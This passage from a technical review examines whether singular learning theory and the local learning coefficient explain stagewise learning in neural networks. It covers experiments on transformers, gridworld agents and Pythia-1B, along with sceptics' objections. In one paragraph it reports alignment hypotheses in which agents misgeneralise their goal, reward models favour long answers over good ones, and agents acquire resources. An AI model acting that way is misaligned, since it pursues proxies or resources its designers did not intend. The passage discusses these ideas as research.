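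They found that changes in the LLC coincided in time with changes in structure or behaviour. They infer a close link between the two but do not claim to have established cause and effect. They also did not sample the global posterior of either network, so the study does not directly test the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), a group outside Timaeus, made a more direct comparison for one part of the induction mechanism. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, they derived the posterior of a one-layer attention network that learns to copy. Their theory predicts a first-order transition as the amount of training data grows, which is the variable in Watanabe's theory, rather than as the number of training steps grows. They confirmed the prediction both by Bayesian sampling and by training with Adam, a common variant of SGD. When they replaced softmax attention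 with a linear version, the transition became second-order, meaning that the change began continuously, and the attention pattern then developed smoothly.

### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

Carroll and colleagues used the trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why a network might learn a general solution and then lose it. Their transformers, with 2.65 million parameters, also learned in-context linear regression, but the linear rules came from a fixed set of M rules. A network can solve this problem by applying ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule, or by memorising the M rules and weighting them by how well they fit the examples. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution but fails on new rules.

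The outcome depended on M, the number of training rules. Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended up close to the memorising solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. Networks trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and their error on new rules fell and later rose.

The free energy formula suggests an explanation. With few rules, memorising is simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network should go straight to memorising. With more rules, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the network should learn ridge regression first and switch to memorising later. With very many rules, the switch should come so late that training ends before it happens.

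To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. The LLC of the memorising solution rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the M where the temporary ridge stage began to appear. It stopped rising above 32 rules, however. They had not expected this, and it may mean that the networks memorised the rules only approximately. They did not measure the LLC during the runs that switched solutions, so the claim that each switch follows the trade-off is an inference from the end points, with training time standing in for the sample size.

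The theory predicts that, with enough data, the posterior always ends up at the memorising solution, but networks trained on 362 or more rules never moved away from the ridge regression solution. Carroll and colleagues list insufficient training, limited network capacity and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference as possible reasons, but reach no firm conclusion.

### Reinforcement learning

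In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, first posted in January 2026) extends Watanabe's formula to this setting. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best possible expected reward. The result holds for the best policies if no possible course of events earns more than the optimal expected reward from its starting point, as in environments without randomness. For worse policies that are local minima of the regret, the result requires a version of the relatively finite variance condition, which has to be checked separately.

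Elliott and colleagues then trained agents in a simulated grid of 11 × 11 cells, where a mouse has to find cheese. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest its location was random. They estimated the LLC in 25 independently trained agents:

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, by way of the cheese if it lies on a shortest path | 126 | 47 |
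| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply and the LLC rose at each transition, consistent with the theory. In the second half of phase 3, the LLC declined gradually in every run while behaviour hardly changed, which Elliott and colleagues attribute to SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy. They chose the training settings to maximise the share of runs with two transitions, so the results provide little evidence about how common such stages are. Under some other settings, the agents skipped phase 2. The experiment tracked only SGD, and Elliott and colleagues leave open exactly how SGD relates to the posterior.

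Elliott and colleagues see a direct implication for alignment. An agent whose training stopped in phase 2 would seek the corner, although its designer wanted it to seek cheese. The posterior can favour such a policy over the intended one if the policy's LLC is lower by more than n/log n times its extra regret. With a million episodes, n/log n is about 72,000, so the posterior would still favour a policy with 0.001 more regret if its LLC were more than 72 lower. They suggest that a similar preference for simplicity may make reward models favour long answers over good ones, or lead agents to acquire resources because one general strategy is simpler than many specialised ones. The gridworld experiment does not test either suggestion.

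### Larger models

The transformers in these studies have at most about 3 million parameters, and work on larger models has so far dealt mainly with other questions. *Towards Spectroscopy*, for example, measured how a language model with 14 million parameters responds to patterns in text, and used those responses to group the patterns into 510 interpretable clusters. It found that the clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is evidence about the structure of trained models rather than about transitions between phases.

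In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) come closer to addressing how networks develop during training. They studied 154 training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a public language model with a billion parameters. They first identified the parts of the network that match closing brackets to opening ones, by altering parts and observing the effect. They then measured how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters of each of its 144 components.

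Changes in this sensitivity between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in a component's causal effect (median 0.51), but much of the correlation reflected a trend common to the whole model. Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard LLC estimator at this scale. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they strengthened the pull towards the trained parameter enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the prior. Pythia-1B learns bracket matching gradually and incompletely, so the study tests whether geometry and mechanism change together, but not whether they change abruptly.

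## The case against, and the points on which the two sides differ

Watanabe's theorem concerns the posterior of a fixed model as the number of data points n goes to infinity, whereas a training run takes a finite number of steps, often on a data set of fixed size. Sceptics argue that the theorem applies to stages in training only if three further claims hold: more training time has the same effect as a larger n, SGD favours the same regions as the posterior, and the free energy formula is accurate at values of n far from the limit. If any of these fails, the LLC may still be a useful measurement, but transitions of the posterior do not explain its changes.

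Sceptics also have a rival explanation, because gradient descent produces plateaus and sudden drops in simple models that involve no posterior. The theory's own experiments have had mixed results. The LLC fell in several of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found, and SGD never made the jump from pentagon to hexagon, where the formula had its clearest numerical success.

### Training time and sample size

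Carroll concedes that Bayesian inference has no notion of training time. The nearest quantity is n, the number of data points, whereas SGD training is measured in steps, and Carroll calls the gap between the two a fundamental open question. In their experiments on the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues kept the data set fixed throughout each run, so the posterior could not jump, but SGD still moved from one critical point to another.

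A commenter on Carroll's work suggested that current practice narrows the gap between training steps and sample size, since large language models are often trained on each example only once. Carroll broadly agreed. With batches of size B, such a network has trained on Bt examples after t steps, so every step corresponds to a definite n. But this only converts steps into examples. The posterior at n assigns a density to every parameter using all n examples, regardless of where training began, while SGD takes a small step from its current position. In single-pass training, halving an already small learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps, and therefore examples, needed for a given drop in loss, but it does not change the posterior's critical sample size.

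Murfet assigns the posterior's jump to statistical physics and the drop in loss during training to the theory of dynamical systems, and he links the two through the critical points of the loss. He does not claim that their timing matches. He argues that, for a large enough sample size n, the only real obstacle to a Bayesian transition underlying a given drop is that the later phase might not have the higher local learning coefficient (LLC).

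This makes the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis testable but weak. By the formula for the critical sample size, any move to lower loss and higher λ has some n at which the free energies of the two phases cross. Finding opposing staircases is therefore nearly the same as confirming the hypothesis, and neither predicts when SGD will move or explains why. Murfet has said that nobody had established Bayesian transitions outside toy networks, though he was fairly confident that they exist. Lavie and colleagues have since derived one for a one-layer attention network.

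### Whether SGD favours the same regions

The posterior favours degenerate regions because it adds up the probability of every parameter in them, which SGD does not do. One critic in an online discussion granted that SGD might tend towards broad basins, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the singular points where several valleys of low loss meet. Skalse, whose main criticism of the theory is a different one, thinks the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling matters little, because experiments have found them similar. Murfet, who supports the theory, thinks the difference is probably larger than Skalse does, so supporters and critics are not neatly divided on this point.

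Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) give the most developed reply to the objection in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late part of training as diffusion through a porous material, where the pores are regions of low loss and the LLC (λ) measures how the pore volume scales. Other things being equal, the time the diffusing parameter takes to leave such a region is proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the height of loss it can reach. At ε = 0.01, lowering λ by 1 makes the stay a hundred times longer. On this account, SGD takes longer to leave degenerate points, so nothing has to attract it to them.

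They then ask where SGD settles within a region. If γ sets the strength of the gradient's pull, the long-run distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−γ Lₙ(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ)

Here D measures how fast the parameter diffuses, and ξ is the length scale over which one averages the motion. The spectral dimension dₛ describes how quickly SGD spreads into new regions of parameter space. This formula has γ/D where the posterior has n, so SGD would sample a tempered posterior, with a correction for how accessible each region is.

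The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate and noise of equal strength in every direction. The last assumption is doubtful. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the curvature of the loss, which is close to zero in flat directions. They prove that the difference between this noise and uniform noise vanishes as the learning rate shrinks or the batches grow. But the noise vanishes at the same rate, so they have not shown that the noise becomes uniform relative to its size.

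Their experiments support parts of the picture. In language models with 1 to 33 million parameters, the distance the weights travelled closely followed a power law in time (r² = 0.98). This is weaker evidence for the role of λ than it looks, because they calculated dₛ by multiplying the slope of the power law by 2λ. λ therefore cancels from their predicted bound, dₛ ≤ λ, which only requires the slope to be at most one half. Better evidence comes from networks they trained with SGD to recognise digits, where the LLC correlated strongly with total distance travelled. With Adam, the correlation largely disappeared.

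To compare SGD with the posterior, they trained a small network from 500 random starting points on 512 data points and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD put more weight on one cluster than the posterior did, and after the correction the two distributions almost coincided. However, they chose ξ to make the theoretical distribution fit SGD's. They also started the posterior sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC, so they were unlikely to find a region that has high posterior probability but that SGD never reaches.

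Even if the result is right, it explains little about transitions in mid-training. It describes a local steady state and requires λ to be roughly constant across the region, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker expect to be true away from phase transitions. They also saw sudden jumps in weights and LLC with small batches, and they say the equation needs a further term for these, which they do not work out. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, they limit the claim to plain SGD and add that the steady state may not exist.

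### Whether the formula holds at realistic sample sizes

Joar Skalse, who has worked on why neural networks generalise, objects to the theory's reliance on the limit of infinite data. Classical learning theory already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved learner generalises if it has enough data. Skalse argues that a theorem about the limit cannot solve the puzzle of why neural networks generalise from little data. A low λ also does not guarantee a simple function. Skalse constructed a 15-parameter model of polynomials in which a more complicated polynomial has the lower λ, so Bayesian learning would favour it over a simpler one that fits equally well.

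Murfet accepts much of this. He replies that λ measures how much more information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, not the complexity of a function in itself, and that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise. He thinks the theory is mainly valuable for understanding transitions, and Skalse agrees that it could help there. Murfet says only experiments can settle how large n must be for the limiting formula to hold. He points to the toy model of superposition, where the formula worked at a few hundred data points, but leaves open whether it works for language models. The toy model is a favourable case because it has only 18 parameters.

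Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a more technical objection, which applies even if training is perfectly Bayesian. The theorem keeps the number of parameters fixed while the number of data points, n, grows. Vaintrob argues that in a large network, the n needed to guarantee that the formula is accurate may be exponential in some power of the number of parameters. The formula also depends on exact singularities, which almost any small imperfection in the model or the data removes.

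A one-parameter loss illustrates the second problem. If K = w⁴, then λ = 1/4. Adding a small quadratic term, so that K = w⁴ + 0.01w², raises λ to 1/2, but the term matters only very close to the minimum. Below about 10,000 data points, the posterior still behaves as if λ were 1/4, and it behaves as the theorem predicts only well above that number. An approximate singularity can therefore govern learning over a wide range of n, provided that the large and small effects differ clearly in size.

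Vaintrob doubts that real networks have such a separation. His example is a network that learns to write a matrix as the product of two others. The theory makes a distinctive prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in independent directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. But in trained networks, the singular values of weight matrices fall off roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.5, the hundredth value is only 0.5% larger than the next, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat the values as zero. Vaintrob reports that the singular approximation then fails to predict even how the free energy grows with n, but he leaves out most of the derivation.

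The other example is modular addition, the standard setting for grokking. A network trains on part of the addition table for remainders modulo a prime p. It fits the training examples early but starts to answer the held-out ones correctly only much later, often abruptly. Vaintrob cites an analysis based on mean field theory, which replaces the influence of all other neurons on a given neuron with their average. To first order, each neuron's weights are a random draw from one fixed distribution. The free energy comes from the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution, and no singularity is involved. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirm this prediction, which holds until n becomes exponential in the number of neurons.

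Vaintrob disputes Timaeus's explanation of the measurements but does not dismiss the measurements themselves. He and Nina Panickssery found that the LLC estimator distinguishes networks that have learned modular addition from those that have memorised it. The quantity it estimates is a kind of heat capacity, which is meaningful whether or not singularities control the posterior. He would like researchers to describe such results in thermodynamic terms instead.

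The experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) are relevant to both sides. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of polynomial models with up to about a thousand coefficients, each fitted to 500 data points. These models are regular, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval creates singularities, but that cannot be right, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. More likely, 500 points are too few to detect changes in most of the high-degree coefficients, which is the kind of finite-sample failure that sceptics have in mind. For products of two low-rank matrices, however, the estimates followed the theoretical curve closely, at about 12% below it.

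Lakkapragada also tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The hypothesis is based on an analogy with chemistry, where reaction time grows exponentially with the energy barrier. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the delay fell as the measured change in free energy rose. Lakkapragada counts this as support, but the correlation was weak, and the formula as printed implies the opposite slope, so even the direction is hard to interpret. In a second experiment, on 60 toy models of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

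Both experiments compared the states before and after the transition, but neither measured a barrier between them. The training set for modular addition was also fixed at about 1,120 examples, so the test could not show a posterior jumping as n grows. Grokking also fits poorly with a single jump, since it can take up most of a training run. Carroll guesses that the network passes through many transitions, each to a region with lower λ and equal accuracy.

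### Plateaus and drops without a posterior

The sceptics' best alternative explanation comes from deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Levine presents a solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for two matrices under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps and no noise. For suitable starting weights, the problem separates into independent modes. Each mode has a strength s in the data and a learned coefficient a, which starts near zero and has to reach s.

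The coefficient is a product, a = uv, with one factor from each matrix. Gradient flow on the loss ½(s − uv)² changes u at a rate proportional to v(s − uv), and v at a rate proportional to u(s − uv). If the two factors start equal, they stay equal, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so stronger modes grow faster. As a approaches s, the growth stops. A mode starting from a₀ is half learned at the time (τ/2s) · log(s/a₀ − 1).

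The next table gives the times for three modes that all start at one millionth, with τ = 1. The initial excess loss is 7.

| Strength of mode | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | Excess loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 0 |

On each plateau, the network is near a saddle, a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The loss falls in steps because the network slowly escapes one saddle after another. Levine notes that Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz have proved a similar result for a nonlinear two-layer network whose target depends on only a few of its inputs. There is no comparably exact account of the networks used in practice.

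The order of the drops cannot distinguish this explanation from a Bayesian one. Leaving out a mode of strength s raises the loss by ½s², so the critical-sample-size formula, if applied here, also predicts that the posterior picks up stronger modes first. The two explanations differ on timing, since halving s roughly doubles the waiting time under gradient flow but quadruples the critical n/log n if each mode adds the same amount to λ. Smaller starting weights also delay every drop under gradient flow but do not affect the posterior.

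The definition of the LLC also doesn't apply at saddles, because it requires a local minimum. With one mode, the saddle is at u = v = 0, and the loss is lower wherever u and v are both slightly positive or both slightly negative, which is half of all nearby parameters. The volume of parameters with loss less than ε above the saddle's therefore always includes that half, however small ε is, so its scaling with ε gives no useful exponent. The usual estimator still returns a number, but its samples can drift to lower loss and make the estimate negative.

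In September 2026, Levine posed this difficulty as an open problem called "Opposing staircases". The problem is to find the right local measure of complexity at each saddle of a deep linear network, calculate it, and prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls. Levine offers one candidate, the exponent for the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

The one-mode case counts against this candidate, because the exponent falls along with the loss. Near the saddle, the condition becomes s|uv| < ε, which covers an area proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where uv = s, it is 1/2. In a larger network, the exponent cannot exceed 1 at any saddle, because the parameters with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface, and those with a loss within ε of that value fill a layer at least proportional to ε in thickness. The exponent therefore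 has little room to rise from one saddle to the next. A different measure might still rise in steps as the loss falls, but until someone finds one, there is no proof that the LLC rises, even in the simplest model of staged learning.

A summary figure can also change suddenly without a sudden change inside the network. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the network gets each one right with probability p. If p rises gradually from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of tasks completed without error jumps from 11% to 60%. Conversely, several modes of similar strength in a linear network can each switch on quickly and still add up to a smooth loss curve. The LLC is a single figure for all the parameters in a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal mechanisms, treats detecting a transition and attributing it to components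 as separate tasks. A stage boundary in the LLC curve detects a transition but does not attribute it to components.
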